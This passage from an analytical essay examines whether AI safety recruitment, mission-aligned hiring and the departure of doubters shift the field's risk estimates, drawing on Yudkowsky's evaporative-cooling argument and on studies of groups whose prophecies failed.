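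*Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points to another result, that 30% of alumni would have taken part without a stipend. It argues that these people would probably have entered the field anyway, and that MATS may be "measuring its selection function and reporting it as its treatment effect". Comparing alumni with similar applicants who narrowly missed a place would help to settle this, but MATS had not published such a comparison with its survey. Later figures have the same weakness. MATS now reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni work in the field, and LASR Labs, a London research programme, reports 90% for its own.

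These figures describe careers and motives, and none of them measures p(doom). Field's survey comes closest to providing data on fellows' beliefs, but it included only a few safety researchers, most of whom had already been admitted to a fellowship, and it has no answers from applicants the fellowship rejected.

### Grants

People who can't get a fellowship, or who have just finished one, sometimes live on a grant. BlueDot Impact offers $20,000 to $200,000 to people who leave a job to enter the field. Open Philanthropy recommended about $7.5 million between 2022 and 2025 for careers that could reduce global catastrophic risks (Good Ventures, *Support for Career Development and Transitions*). Someone who considers those risks negligible would struggle to justify an application for this funding.

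Grants may let in people who worry less than earlier entrants did. Without a grant, only someone very worried or very well off would give up a salary to work on AI risk. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the safety organization Apollo Research, says a grant settled his questions about whether the move was financially responsible. He was already worried, but a grant could have the same effect on someone with a mortgage whose p(doom) is 3%.

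### Mission-aligned hiring

Mission-aligned hiring means choosing people who can do the job and also share the organization's purpose, which in AI safety is usually to reduce the chance of catastrophe. BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* tells job seekers they don't need years of experience in the field, "but you do need to care". Employers want applicants who can "articulate why this work matters from their own perspective", preferably with past career choices that support what they say.

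The organizations in BlueDot's guidance have fewer than 50 staff and can't match the salaries of large technology companies, which is part of why they look for people with another reason to stay. They also have few managers to spare. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that a lack of senior people to supervise newcomers was a major limit on growth. An employee who cares about the goal needs less supervision. This matters most when results are hard to measure, as *Organizational alignment* argues about research into how to make the long-term future go well. A manager might need years to find out whether a research agenda was worth pursuing.

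The objection most relevant to p(doom) is that the same policy screens out informed doubters. Suppose an economist spends a year studying the arguments, concludes that the chance of extinction is 0.5%, and applies to a safety organization. A policy that tested only for caring would admit her, since 0.5% of eight billion people is 40 million expected deaths, which is an excellent reason to care. It would lose people who put the chance at 0.001%, because they would sensibly work on something else. So if employers apply mission-aligned hiring as they describe it, applicants need only a modest minimum estimate of the risk.

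*New talent is coming to AI safety* reports on 25 interviews, 18 with experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven with leaders and recruiters. Five interviewees on the hiring side described questions that were meant to test values but measured familiarity with the community, such as which events someone had attended and whether they used its vocabulary. A person with no strong opinion about AI risk could pass such a test after a few months of conferences. One career changer tried different descriptions of the same experience, depending on whether the employer seemed to care more about alignment or competence. This kind of screening probably selects more for time spent among worried people than for worry itself.

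Personal recommendations may filter entrants more than either. MATS's interviewees gave more weight to having worked with a candidate, or hearing from a trusted colleague who had, than to interviews and publications. This is a reasonable way to judge research ability, and it doesn't require the candidate to be worried about AI risk. But trusted colleagues mostly recommend people they have worked with, who have already been through the earlier stages. Employers can also combine a test of skill with an interest in motives. In *Nine team members share how they found their way to effective philanthropy*, Open Philanthropy says that it relies on "identity-blind work tests" and invites people who "share our commitment to doing the most good possible".

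Informed doubters might put less effort into a project they expect to be unnecessary, and a small team that hired them could spend a lot of time debating its premise. An organization can also pay outside critics to review its work, but it has to know which critics to ask, and a field that rarely employs people who put the risk at 0.5% will know few of them well. The case for insisting on a shared mission is strongest for posts that set an organization's direction, but a shared mistake would also do the most damage in those posts.

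### Entry without much worry

AI companies offer safety researchers high salaries and interesting problems, so a machine-learning engineer with a p(doom) of 1% can take a safety post without giving up much. MATS's interviewees said that the companies mostly use their own engineers, who already know the systems, to fill jobs that involve putting safety methods into products. These engineers may never have attended a university group or read Yudkowsky. If they count as entrants, they probably lower the field's average p(doom).

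Research programmes that select on technical ability have a similar effect. Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Funds New AI Safety Program & Talent Pipeline* reports that OpenAI's safety fellowship for 2026–27 gives priority to "empirically grounded, technically strong work". More than 40% of the first group in Anthropic's fellowship later joined the company full-time, so someone who takes a fellowship for the research experience can end up with a career in safety. MATS offered a $15,000 stipend plus housing and meals for 12 weeks in summer 2026, which is attractive to a student who merely likes the mathematics.

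It is less clear which way government hiring shifts the field's risk beliefs. Experience in government has no obvious connection with p(doom), and MATS's interviewees wanted more of it among people doing policy work. But in a comment on *New talent is coming to AI safety*, a public-health worker with more than 20 years' experience said several people had told her that former officials were "too rigid and rule-bound" for the field. Governments also recruit from the field's own programmes, whose alumni have already been through the earlier filters. LASR Labs, for example, lists the UK's AI Security Institute among its alumni's employers.

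### "Bad Omens" and later practice

The best-known criticism of early recruitment came from inside effective altruism, in a post that drew 132 comments on the Effective Altruism Forum. Hawking (2022), in *Bad omens in current community building*, argued that some student groups tried so hard to engage large numbers of new people that they undermined good reasoning and drove away "great people", many of them the ones the movement most needed. Hawking was concerned about losing careful thinkers, whatever their views on AI risk. But if a hurried pitch puts off the students most inclined to check an argument, their objections never reach the fellowships and employers, however open-minded those are.

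*My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA*, a later critique of the Centre for Effective Altruism, argues that selection, incentives and recruitment methods increasingly explain agreement within effective altruism better than open inquiry does. This is one observer's judgement, and the opinion polls on social media that the post also cites can't test it.

Coefficient Giving's grantmaker accepts that recruitment can do harm, but expects it to be very beneficial when thoughtful and well-informed people run it. The 2023 survey partly supports this, since it suggests that recruitment changes careers. But it only reached people who stayed, so it leaves out those Hawking thought the groups had driven away. MATS has responded to a related worry, that the field might grow too fast to keep its standards. It agreed that rapid growth would be risky if advanced AI were far off, but argued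 that shorter timelines made it worth the risk to train more researchers quickly.

Some practices have changed since 2022. The grantmaker thinks that newcomers now more often encounter AI safety directly than through effective altruism. The career changers in *New talent is coming to AI safety* had an average of 15 years' experience in fields such as law, health care and government, and one organization had 670 applicants for a single post. With that many applicants, employers can spend less effort on persuading people to apply and must filter more at the application stage, where MATS is considering a stronger filter. MATS (2026), an overview of its selection data, recommends keeping the risk-ranking question for the autumn round and making referees from AI safety organizations more visible to mentors. In a memo that MATS's analysts cite, Chris Ackerman argues for filtering more aggressively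 on commitment to safety.

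## Evaporative cooling of group beliefs

Doubters who get past the recruitment filters may still be the first to leave. Yudkowsky (2007) named this pattern evaporative cooling in *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*. He was trying to explain why some cults hold their beliefs more strongly after a prophecy fails or a founder turns out to have misbehaved. The Jehovah's Witnesses, who expected Armageddon in 1975, and the Unarians, who expected a fleet of spaceships that September, both survived their failed prophecies.

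### Yudkowsky's argument

Physicists use evaporation to cool a gas of trapped atoms to almost absolute zero. The atoms move at different speeds, which change as they collide. The trap's energy barrier is a little higher than the atoms' average energy, so only unusually fast atoms can escape. Each escaping atom carries away more than the average energy, so the average energy of the remaining atoms falls, even though the escape itself doesn't slow any of them down.

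In the analogy, the atoms are members and their energy is doubt. A failed prophecy gives every member a reason to leave, but Yudkowsky expects a relatively sceptical member, who had been moderating the others, to leave first. He mentions a member of the flying-saucer group in *When Prophecy Fails* (a classic study that researchers have since disputed) who walked out as soon as the saucer failed to land. He gives no evidence that this person had doubted more than the rest. Instead, he asks readers who would get fed up first and treats the answer as obvious.

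In the second stage, the remaining fanatics argue with slightly milder fanatics instead of moderates, so the middle position they settle on is more extreme than before. Anyone undecided hears arguments from only one side. Members may then encourage each other until they become more fanatical as individuals.

The physics of evaporative cooling doesn't help much with this second stage, because collisions between atoms keep producing new fast ones, and it isn't obvious that conversations between believers keep producing new doubters. Yudkowsky compared this stage to a nuclear chain reaction. When readers wanted to extend the cooling analogy, he replied that this works only with "mathematically precise metaphors".

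The usual explanation of why cults survive was cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash with each other or with one's own actions. Someone who has given away all her property because she expects flying saucers to arrive can hardly bear to admit that they aren't coming. She looks for thoughts that ease the discomfort and ends up believing more firmly. On this account, the group becomes more fanatical because its members do, whereas in the first stage of evaporative cooling it becomes more fanatical without any member changing.

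If dissonance is responsible, the beliefs of the people who gave up most should harden most, even if nobody leaves. If cooling is responsible, the hardening should depend on how many people leave and what they believed. Both could happen in the same group, and an interviewer who met the members only once, after the crisis, could not tell them apart. Patri Friedman, one of the first people to comment on the essay, guessed, without giving figures, that cooling as Yudkowsky described it was real but had a smaller effect than dissonance.

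### What has to be true

The argument has four premises:

1. Something gives members a reason to leave, such as evidence against the shared belief or a scandal.
2. Members who hold the belief weakly are more likely to leave than those who hold it strongly.
3. Too few moderates join to replace them.
4. The people who remain influence each other.

Premises 1 to 3 are enough to make the group's average more extreme. The influence in premise 4 could also make individual members more extreme.

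In a hypothetical field of 100 people, 40 doubters put p(doom) at 10% and 60 firm members put it at 40%, so the average is 28%. Then a new method for controlling AI systems works better than anyone expected, and everyone lowers their estimate by 5 points. If everyone stayed, the average would drop to 23%. But the news also makes some of them wonder whether the field still needs them, and a tenth of the firm members and a larger share of the doubters leave.

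| Doubters who leave | People remaining | Change due to evidence | Change due to departures | New average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 40 | 74 | −5 | +3.9 | 26.9% |
| 24 of 40 | 70 | −5 | +5.1 | 28.1% |
| 30 of 40 | 64 | −5 | +7.3 | 30.3% |

In this example, at least 24 of the 40 doubters have to leave before the departures outweigh the evidence. If only half leave, the average still ends up below where it began. If 30 leave, the average rises by 2.3 points even though the news made everybody less worried, and firm members go from 60% of the field to 84%.

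The shock matters less than the essay's opening suggests. Without any news, the same loss of half the doubters would have raised the average from 28% to 31.9%. Evidence against the belief makes a rise surprising, but it also makes one less likely, because it lowers people's estimates. A scandal may be more likely to cause a visible rise, because it can drive people away without giving them any evidence about AI.

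The result depends on who leaves. If people leave at random after the news, the average stays at about 23% however many go. If half of the firm members and a tenth of the doubters leave, it falls to 18.6%. Firm members could leave at a higher rate because people who care most about a cause sometimes have the strongest reasons to leave an organization that they think has betrayed it.

Replacements can undo the effect quickly. In the case where 30 doubters leave, seven newcomers with estimates of 5% would bring the average back below 28%. Filling all 36 vacancies with people whose average was 23%, like the field's just after the news, would bring it to 27.7%. But employers who hire for commitment may not find such people, and if every replacement were as worried as the firm members, the average would rise to 32%. Carvalho and Sacks (2023), in *Radicalisation*, analyse a mathematical model of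 an organization that deliberately screens out moderates and recruits only radicals. The group shrinks at first and then becomes larger and more extreme. Yudkowsky's groups, by contrast, can lose their moderates without anyone planning it.

If the remaining members don't influence each other, the average stays at 30.3% and no individual becomes more extreme. If discussion pulled everyone to the average, the ten remaining doubters would rise from 5% to 30.3% and the 54 firm members would fall from 35% to 30.3%. The departures would still have mattered, because the full hundred would have met at 23%. The firm members would become firmer only if discussion pushed people beyond the views they started with, as it does in experiments on group polarization.

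### Hardin's earlier version

Yudkowsky couldn't recall seeing the analogy elsewhere, but allowed that someone might have noted it before. The underlying idea, without the comparison to physics, goes back at least to the political theorist Russell Hardin's chapter *The Crippled Epistemology of Extremism* (2002), in which he tried to explain fanaticism without treating fanatics as mad. Hardin argued that people get most of what they know from others, so someone who hears only from a few like-minded people may hold extreme views that are reasonable given what they have heard.

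*A fanatic is a person who cannot change their mind*, a blog post summarizing the chapter, describes the process in steps. People who always lose in ordinary politics may give up on it and find a group that agrees with them. Over time the less committed tend to leave, and those who remain identify more strongly with the group's beliefs. If the group then becomes isolated, its members start to assume the worst about outsiders and exaggerate how much outsiders target them. This strengthens loyalty and makes it harder for anyone to learn that the group is wrong.

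The legal scholars Sunstein and Vermeule (2009), in *Conspiracy Theories*, cite pages 9 to 12 of Hardin's chapter for the claim that people select themselves into and out of groups with extreme views. Once a group's median view starts to move, they write, "doubters and halfway-believers will tend to depart while intense believers remain". They add that the group may shrink, but may also attract newcomers who are even more committed. Sunstein (2019), in *Conformity and the Dangers of Group Polarization*, makes the same point about members who leave because they reject the group's direction.

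The two versions put events in a different order. In Yudkowsky's, a shock drives the doubters out and the remaining members then drift. In Sunstein and Vermeule's, the group drifts first, without needing a failed prophecy, and the doubters leave because of it, which adds to the drift. Yudkowsky's version should produce a jump after a crisis, while Sunstein and Vermeule's could produce a slow rise over many years with a trickle of resignations, which an observer could easily mistake for people gradually changing their minds.

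The older versions don't provide better evidence that doubters leave first. Sunstein and Vermeule give no figures for departures, and the chapter they cite for the claim is theoretical. The blog post also claims, following an earlier book by Sunstein, that groups polarize more when leaving is easy. Both claims are plausible, but the size of each effect remains an open question.

### Four cases

Yudkowsky's best-known example is the Objectivist movement around the novelist Ayn Rand. He writes that when her followers learned of her long affair with Nathaniel Branden, a substantial fraction followed Branden into a looser version of her philosophy. Those who stayed were people who "really, really believed in her", and perhaps some undecided people who then heard only one side. Yudkowsky thinks this may explain why the Ayn Rand Institute is "(reportedly) more fanatical" than the original group.

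Yudkowsky says this "reportedly" happened, but he cites no measure of how fervent anyone was before the split or how many people went each way. The institute opened in 1985, three years after Rand's death and 17 years after her break with Branden, which leaves plenty of time for other causes. A commenter called Adirian, himself an Objectivist, thought the split was between people who saw Objectivism as a complete set of values and people who saw it as a way of thinking. He thought the first group already lived by those values, and he didn't consider them fanatics. If he is right, the split need not have made either side more extreme.

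Yudkowsky saw his other example himself, on a mailing list for transhumanists, who want to use technology to go beyond human limits. A small group of social democrats insulted every libertarian on the list. Most of the libertarians left, most of the rest stopped posting, and the list moved substantially to the left. He doesn't name the list or count its members, but it is a better example than the Objectivists because he knew roughly who left and why.

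This case also differs from the cults in two ways. The libertarians had received only abuse, not evidence against their views. Some of them may also have stopped posting but kept reading, in which case part of the shift was in who spoke. A reader of the list would have seen the same change whether they had left or just gone silent.

LessWrong users later discussed a polygamist group that had broken away from the Mormon church about a century earlier. Its leader, serving a life sentence, continued to issue orders from prison, banning bicycles, trampolines and children's toys. His followers obeyed, and the group appeared to have become more committed after a shock. According to the discussion, only about 1% of members had left, far too few for departures to explain much of this. If average commitment had been 80 on a scale of 0 to 100, and every leaver had been at zero, their leaving would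 have raised the average to 80.8. Cognitive dissonance, or fear of a leader who could punish disobedience, would fit better. However, nobody had measured commitment, and the reports of what members obeyed came largely from critics and relatives.

The case closest to AI safety is effective altruism after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's largest donors. A month later, *EA is probably undergoing "Evaporative Cooling" right now* (freedomandutility, 2022), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that the scandal, along with bad publicity over the purchase of a manor house as a conference centre, was probably driving away the people who held the movement's beliefs least strongly. It argued that those who remained might be worse at noticing their own mistakes. The post suggested that local groups aim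 for moderately engaged members, who might offer more useful criticism than highly engaged ones.

The post contains no data on who was leaving, and the replies criticized it on several grounds. One person who answered freedomandutility thought the people most likely to leave were those who cared deeply about transparency or evidence and couldn't reconcile the movement's conduct with either. These people would leave because they held the movement's principles strongly. This is the best objection in the thread because, if it is right, the doubters don't leave first and the effect would be reversed. The same commenter accepted that evaporative cooling would fit a different group, people who simply didn't want the bad publicity.

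Another commenter was "extremely sceptical" that the model applied at all, saying that its "only empirical support is the three anecdotes in the original post". He wanted regressions, detailed case studies, or a record of people using the model successfully. A reply called this too dismissive of social science. The sceptic was right about the evidence. If a larger share of doubters than believers leaves, the average belief among those who remain rises by simple arithmetic, but three anecdotes can't settle whether doubters do leave more often.

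Several people replied that the forum was full of criticism, more than some of them wanted, which would be surprising if its critics had left. One was a newcomer who didn't consider himself an effective altruist, found the attacks on the movement shallow, and had stayed to say so. The forum was also growing. *2022 was a year of continued growth for CEA and our programs*, a critical post about the Centre for Effective Altruism, quotes the Centre's figure that the forum grew about 2.9 times in 2022 and attributes some of that growth to FTX. This figure measures activity and doesn't show who left. The surge in criticism was also recent, and a supporter of the cooling theory could expect it to fade once the critics had tired of arguing.

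Even if effective altruism did lose its doubters, the AI safety field's average p(doom) could have stayed the same. The FTX collapse was evidence about a donor and the people who had trusted him, not about whether AI is dangerous. A researcher disgusted by it could have stopped attending the movement's conferences but kept her job in AI safety, with her p(doom) unchanged.

### When excluding people helps

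Yudkowsky concludes that groups should tolerate dissent for longer than seems justified. When a group expels its most extreme dissenter, its average moves, and somebody who used to be unremarkable becomes the new outlier. Expelling that person then makes someone else the outlier.

He then gives the case for excluding some people. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn thought that a science makes real progress only once it has a "paradigm", a shared framework with a technical language that excludes outsiders. In Kuhn's account, scientists at first work hard to make themselves understood by other academics, and the work speeds up once they assume that their readers know the technical material. Yudkowsky saw "a core of truth" in this. He also thought that people running a technical mailing list must be willing to turn away kind but uninformed people to get anything done.

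A commenter called denis_bider argued that people who are alike get more done, so excluding dissenters is a good idea if the group is right but speeds it towards the wrong things if it isn't. But a group has to know whether it is right, and the AI safety field has no past extinctions caused by AI to check its beliefs against, so it has little reason to be confident that the people it loses were the mistaken ones.

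Kuhn's exclusion also differs from cooling because it selects on knowledge rather than belief. A paradigm shuts out people who don't know the material, whatever they would conclude if they did. In AI safety the two are hard to separate, because Field's respondents who knew AI safety terms also tended to worry more. Excluding everyone unfamiliar with "instrumental convergence" from a meeting, even just to save time on explanations, would probably raise the average p(doom) in the room.

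Yudkowsky's compromise was to keep articulate dissenters even if they are annoying. He reasoned that if a group has one famous person who disagrees with everything, someone with a milder objection no longer stands out. The commenter Psy-Kosh instead expected one notorious contrarian to serve as a warning that makes others keep quiet. Psy-Kosh thought several dissenters would be safer than one. Yudkowsky noted that his theory "may not have served me too well in practice".

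## What happened to groups whose prophecies failed

Yudkowsky set out to explain why some groups believe more firmly after a prophecy fails. The best-known evidence that they do is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, which introduced many readers to cognitive dissonance. Festinger's private papers became public in 2025 and have badly damaged the book's credibility. Researchers who studied other groups also did not find the surge in recruiting that the book describes.

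### Dorothy Martin and the flying saucers

In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, believed aliens had told her that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December and that flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before. Her most important followers were a doctor, Charles Laughead, and his wife Lillian, who ran a UFO discussion group in East Lansing, Michigan. The three psychologists joined Martin's group with several paid observers, all posing as believers.

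According to the book, the group had made little effort to win followers before December. When no saucer came, Martin received a "Christmas message" saying that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Members who had refused most interviews now contacted the press themselves. The psychologists thought the believers were seeking converts to reduce their dissonance, since a belief feels more likely to be true when more people hold it. They expected this only if believers were deeply convinced, had taken steps that were hard to undo and had each other's support, and if the prediction was specific and had undeniably failed.

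Thomas Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, compared this account with the researchers' notes and with UFO magazines of the time. He found that the group had been recruiting for months. Martin's messages had urged her since April to spread the news. In August, Laughead sent a letter about the flood to more than fifty people. The psychologists wrote that apparently none of them had published it, but a magazine called *Roundhouse* printed it in September. Some of the notes that Kelly quotes date from 18 and 19 December, after the saucers had first failed to arrive, so Festinger could have counted the recruiting they describe as a response to failure. But the letter and the messages came months earlier.

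Kelly also shows that *When Prophecy Fails* interprets similar events differently. In early December, Martin and a follower spent over an hour explaining the prophecy to a cemetery-plot salesman who came to her house. The book treats this as part of a quiet period. On 18 December, an Air Force sergeant heard the prophecy explained for an hour and a half, and the book uses this to illustrate the group's recruiting.

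The researchers also influenced the group they were watching. Martin decided that Riecken was spiritually important and called him "Brother Henry". When the saucers failed to arrive, Riecken pressed the members to admit it, mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him. Riecken said that he was struggling with his faith, and Laughead replied that he himself had "cut every bridge" and couldn't let himself doubt. Laughead was comforting a man who had asked him for help, so his reply is weaker evidence of dissonance than it sounds. Riecken then went back inside and announced that his doubts had gone, and Martin, who had been in despair, wrote the Christmas message.

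One of the paid observers, Liz Williams, told the Laugheads about an invented dream in which a shining man saved her from a flood. Martin took her arrival as independent confirmation of the prophecy. Researchers and observers made up a third of the membership, according to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, a news report on Kelly's findings. They were only pretending to believe, so they had no reason to leave when the saucers didn't come.

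Kelly argues that the believers soon gave up the prophecy. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically. She spent decades teaching as "Sister Thedra", but she never defended the prediction or the Christmas message in the 24 volumes of her teachings. The Laugheads never formally recanted, and they went on writing and speaking about aliens, but Kelly found no record of them promoting the prediction or the message. He could learn much less about the ordinary members, because the book gave them pseudonyms.

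Nobody disputes that the group broke up. Festinger and his co-authors blamed its legal troubles. Martin fled the Chicago area under threat of commitment to a mental hospital, and the Laugheads were fighting to keep custody of their children. These troubles could have scattered a small group whatever its members believed. Martin's later silence is therefore better evidence than the breakup that she dropped the prophecy.

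### How much of the theory survives

The historian Aaron Gulyas, who studies UFO beliefs, told The Debrief that Kelly's focus on recruiting was "a bit narrow". He thought Kelly should have paid more attention to how Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs after the prophecy failed. He accepted that Festinger's study had ethical problems, but he didn't think they undermined cognitive dissonance as much as Kelly seems to. *Prophecy and Dissonance* (2009) had already objected that scholars were judging the study only on whether believers try to convert others after a failure.

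Kelly answers that belief in aliens was common in those circles before Martin made her prediction. Festinger and his colleagues didn't expect the followers of a failed Christian prophet to abandon Christianity, so by their own standard only belief in Martin's specific prophecy counts. This is a good reply as far as the book is concerned, but less convincing as an account of how people cope with failure, because Martin and Laughead did reinterpret what had happened. Laughead suggested that perhaps "it was our spirits that were lifted". Kelly calls this backtracking, but dissonance theory also predicts such face-saving explanations.

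Kelly goes further and says the authors knew their main claims were false. Their notes do record recruiting that the book left out or played down. But the notes don't show what the authors privately thought about the members' remaining faith, and researchers who expect a certain result can overlook a lot of contrary evidence without lying. Cognitive dissonance theory has evidence from outside this case, so it could be right even though its most famous example is unreliable.

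### Other groups

Hardyck and Braden (1962) studied a Pentecostal group, the Church of the True Word, whose prophet, Mrs Shepard, expected a nuclear war. On 4 July, 135 believers entered fallout shelters, and 103 stayed for 42 days until she told them to come out. They said God had been testing their faith, and they did not try to recruit anyone, although reporters gave them plenty of opportunity. Kelly lists this study among those that found neither lasting conviction nor recruiting. But Balch, Farnsworth and Wilkins (1983), in *When the Bombs Drop*, and Melton (1985), in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation*, describe the members as firm in their faith. Hardyck and Braden interviewed them only afterwards, so there was no earlier measure of their faith for comparison. Thirty-two people, nearly a quarter, had come out early. If they were the doubters, the rest could have sounded firmer than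 the original group even if no one's faith had grown.

The best study concerns a Baha'i sect in Montana whose leader, Leland Jensen, predicted nuclear war for 5:55 p.m. on 29 April 1980. About 150 people in four states planned to enter shelters. Balch and colleagues started watching the group a month beforehand, joined members in three shelters and interviewed 41 members over the following six months. Conviction and recruiting both fell after the prediction failed, although by their account the group met all of Festinger's conditions for both to increase. At the first meeting after the date, Jensen urged his followers to teach as never before and brought a large box of books for them to hand out, but nobody took one.

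On the evening of the failed prophecy, a group from one shelter went out to dinner and nobody mentioned the bombs. Most of them seemed unconcerned, and some members took several months to admit how shaken they had been. A reporter who visited for a day could have wrongly concluded from their silence that their faith was steady.

*Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy* (Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues, 1997) follows the sect through twenty failed dates. Jensen and his deputy, Neal Chase, behaved much as Festinger would have predicted. They issued press releases, explained away each failure and once claimed "a 100 percent track record". Their followers largely stopped preparing, began making excuses before each date as well as afterwards, and turned to committee work. By 1996 the researchers found only one member who still put much weight on the predictions. A 1994 membership list has 66 people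 in Montana and fewer than twenty elsewhere.

Kelly reports that two studies of the Jehovah's Witnesses found that failed prophecies hurt recruitment. Zygmunt (1970) reviewed several of the movement's failed dates, and Singelenberg (1989) studied Dutch Witnesses after 1975. A fall in recruiting doesn't show what existing members believed, but it could raise the group's average commitment if newcomers are usually less committed than veterans.

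### Do such groups usually survive?

Melton argued that groups do survive failed prophecies. He thought that outsiders overrate predictions, which are one part of a system of beliefs, rituals and friendships. After a failure, members usually "spiritualize" the prophecy, deciding that it came true invisibly, and then gather to reassure one another. Dawson (1999) reviewed more cases in *When Prophecy Fails and Faith Persists*. According to Kelly, Dawson warned against relying on Martin's group because it contained so many researchers, but concluded that many groups survive.

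Kelly (2025), in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, argues that this conclusion suffers from survivorship bias, because groups that lasted are easier to find than groups that didn't. Suppose that 100 groups make predictions that fail, and 80 of them soon dissolve. The 20 survivors keep archives, publish books and answer letters, so scholars find 18 of them, but only 9 of the 80 that dissolved. Two thirds of the groups known to scholars survived, compared with one in five of all the groups.

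Kelly says that even the known cases mostly ended in the group's demise. He disputes several that Melton and Dawson count as survivals:

- Both reviews include Martin's group, which dissolved within weeks.
- Of the five groups that Kelly counts in Melton's review, he says that two fell apart immediately, one lost many members and the fate of another can't be verified.
- Dawson lists a Canadian group, the Institute of Applied Metaphysics, as a survivor, although his own source says that it had already ceased to exist.

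Some of the disagreement is about what "survive" means. Melton correctly pointed out that Martin was still respected among UFO believers in 1985, but her 1954 group was long gone. His account of the Universal Link, an international spiritual movement that expected a cosmic revelation by Christmas 1967, quotes prominent members who decided that the revelation had happened invisibly. He gives no membership figures from before or after, and a movement that had lost nine tenths of its members could have produced the same quotations.

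Martin's group and the Baha'i sect are the most useful cases because the observers chose both before the predicted date, so neither was studied merely because it survived. Martin's group dissolved, while the Baha'i sect continued for at least sixteen years with fewer members and much less interest in the apocalypse. Two cases are too few to estimate how often such groups survive.

Melton and Kelly agree more than their titles suggest. Kelly finds that groups do better when they base a prophecy on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, than when it depends on a leader's private revelations. That fits Melton's view that broader beliefs carry people through a failure. People who misread the Bible can go back to it for another interpretation, while Martin's followers had no authority to consult except her.

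### Schism

A group may also split. Unlike members who drift away, people on each side of a split still belong to an organized group, and each group may be more uniform than the original.

Suppose 50 believers are 90% sure that the end is near and another 50 are 50% sure. The average is 70%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The group then splits in half, with 40 of the surer members and 10 of the others in the first branch and everyone else in the second. The first branch averages 82% and the second 58%, with a standard deviation of 16 points in each. Nobody has changed their mind, and the average of all 100 is still 70%, but an interviewer who visited only the first branch would think the movement had become more extreme.

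The Millerites are the best-documented case. William Miller, an American Bible student, predicted that Christ would return in 1843 and later moved the date to 1844. Melton estimates that he had about 50,000 followers. Miller admitted his error after the last date, 22 October 1844, passed, but most of his followers did not give up on the second coming. Some set later dates, including 1854, though fewer people accepted each new one. Others decided that Christ would return soon but that nobody could know when. A third group followed Hiram Edson, who kept the date but concluded that Christ had entered a new part of the heavenly temple that day instead of coming to Earth. This group became the Seventh-day Adventists.

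Each branch brought together people who explained the failure in the same way, so its members probably agreed on that question more than members of the original movement had. Melton gives no 1840s membership figures for the branches, so it isn't possible to calculate how much more uniform they became.

Festinger and his colleagues wrote that Miller's movement had virtually disappeared by the spring of 1845. Melton mocked this claim because the movement's successor groups have several million members today. Both could be largely right if most Millerites drifted away and a small remnant later recruited successfully. Today's membership would then reflect a century and a half of new members, and we could learn little from it about what the original 50,000 did after the prophecy failed. The size of a surviving branch is therefore poor evidence that failure strengthened anyone's faith.

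### Firmer believers or fewer doubters

The case of Martin's group doesn't support evaporative cooling, though some members behaved as the theory predicts. Of the 33 people who attended meetings in East Lansing, the psychologists counted eight as heavily committed, seven as somewhat doubtful and eighteen as hardly members. In Chicago, a new follower whom the book calls Manya went out for a drink with her boyfriend after an early disappointment and never returned. If only the eight heavily committed people in East Lansing had stayed, the group there would have consisted entirely of strong believers, though none of them had become more convinced. But the committed members dispersed too, so there was no lasting core whose belief could become more extreme.

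A year later, in *A Theory of Cognitive Dissonance*, Festinger described the group differently, writing that its 25 to 30 members had believed completely in Martin's messages. Bunk's *It's One of the Most Influential Social Psychology Studies Ever*, an extract from a magazine article on Kelly's work, quotes his claim that at least two mild sceptics "now seemed completely and utterly convinced" after the failure. Such evidence could show that individuals' beliefs became firmer, but here it covers two people and relies on the impressions of observers who had been encouraging the believers.

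In the Baha'i sect, Balch and colleagues found that members who had been through the failures of the 1980s were the least likely to take new dates seriously, while some newer members stored survival gear. Evaporative cooling as Yudkowsky describes it should have made the veterans of 1980 the keenest on later predictions. Nobody defected for six months after the first failure, and those who eventually left usually cited quarrels over doctrine or personal conflicts. The sect may have kept people who were loyal to Jensen and lost people who were not, but that would not have made the remaining members surer about the date of the apocalypse.

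None of this rules out evaporative cooling elsewhere. But in the cases people usually cite, nobody has shown whether the members who remain become more convinced or only seem so because others have left. To find out, researchers would need to measure the same people's conviction before and after the prophecy fails, including those who leave.

### Dates and p(doom)

These cases are a poor guide to what would happen in the AI safety field, because most p(doom) statements don't give a near date. Jensen's followers knew at 5:56 p.m. that he was wrong. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 10% thinks it probably won't happen, so another safe year is only weak evidence against that estimate. Evidence about AI also arrives gradually, and people disagree about what it means. Festinger's conditions of a specific prediction and an undeniable failure are therefore mostly absent, even if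 some researchers are deeply convinced and have given up other careers.

A minority of people do give near dates, and their estimates should change when those dates pass. Suppose someone puts the total chance of catastrophe at 40%, with 30% by 2030 and 10% after that. If 2030 passes safely, her estimate should fall to about 14%, because the later catastrophe accounts for 10 of the remaining 70 percentage points. Someone who also started at 40% but put only 2% on the years before 2030 should fall to just under 39%. If the first person still says 40% in 2031, she needs new evidence that raises the later risk. Without it, she has postponed her prediction much as the Millerites who picked 1854 did.

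## People who left AI safety after lowering their risk estimates

Someone who becomes less worried about AI has less reason to keep working on AI safety. The clearest public example of someone who then quit is Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left a safety job in December 2025. He told the news site Transformer for its article *No, alignment isn't solved* that there was "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work because he thought current methods would be enough.

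### Adrià Garriga-Alonso

While he worked at FAR.AI, a safety research organization, Garriga-Alonso explained his concerns in a Future of Life Institute profile, *Adrià Garriga Alonso*. He expected AI to overtake humans at research and persuasion within a few decades. He thought nobody knew how to make it pursue human values, and that humanity would probably lose control of its future unless that changed. He gave no percentage, but he said the world would probably be safer if neural networks turned out not to have clear goals or make plans. His research then examined the inner workings of a network that does plan, so his later optimism came from something else.

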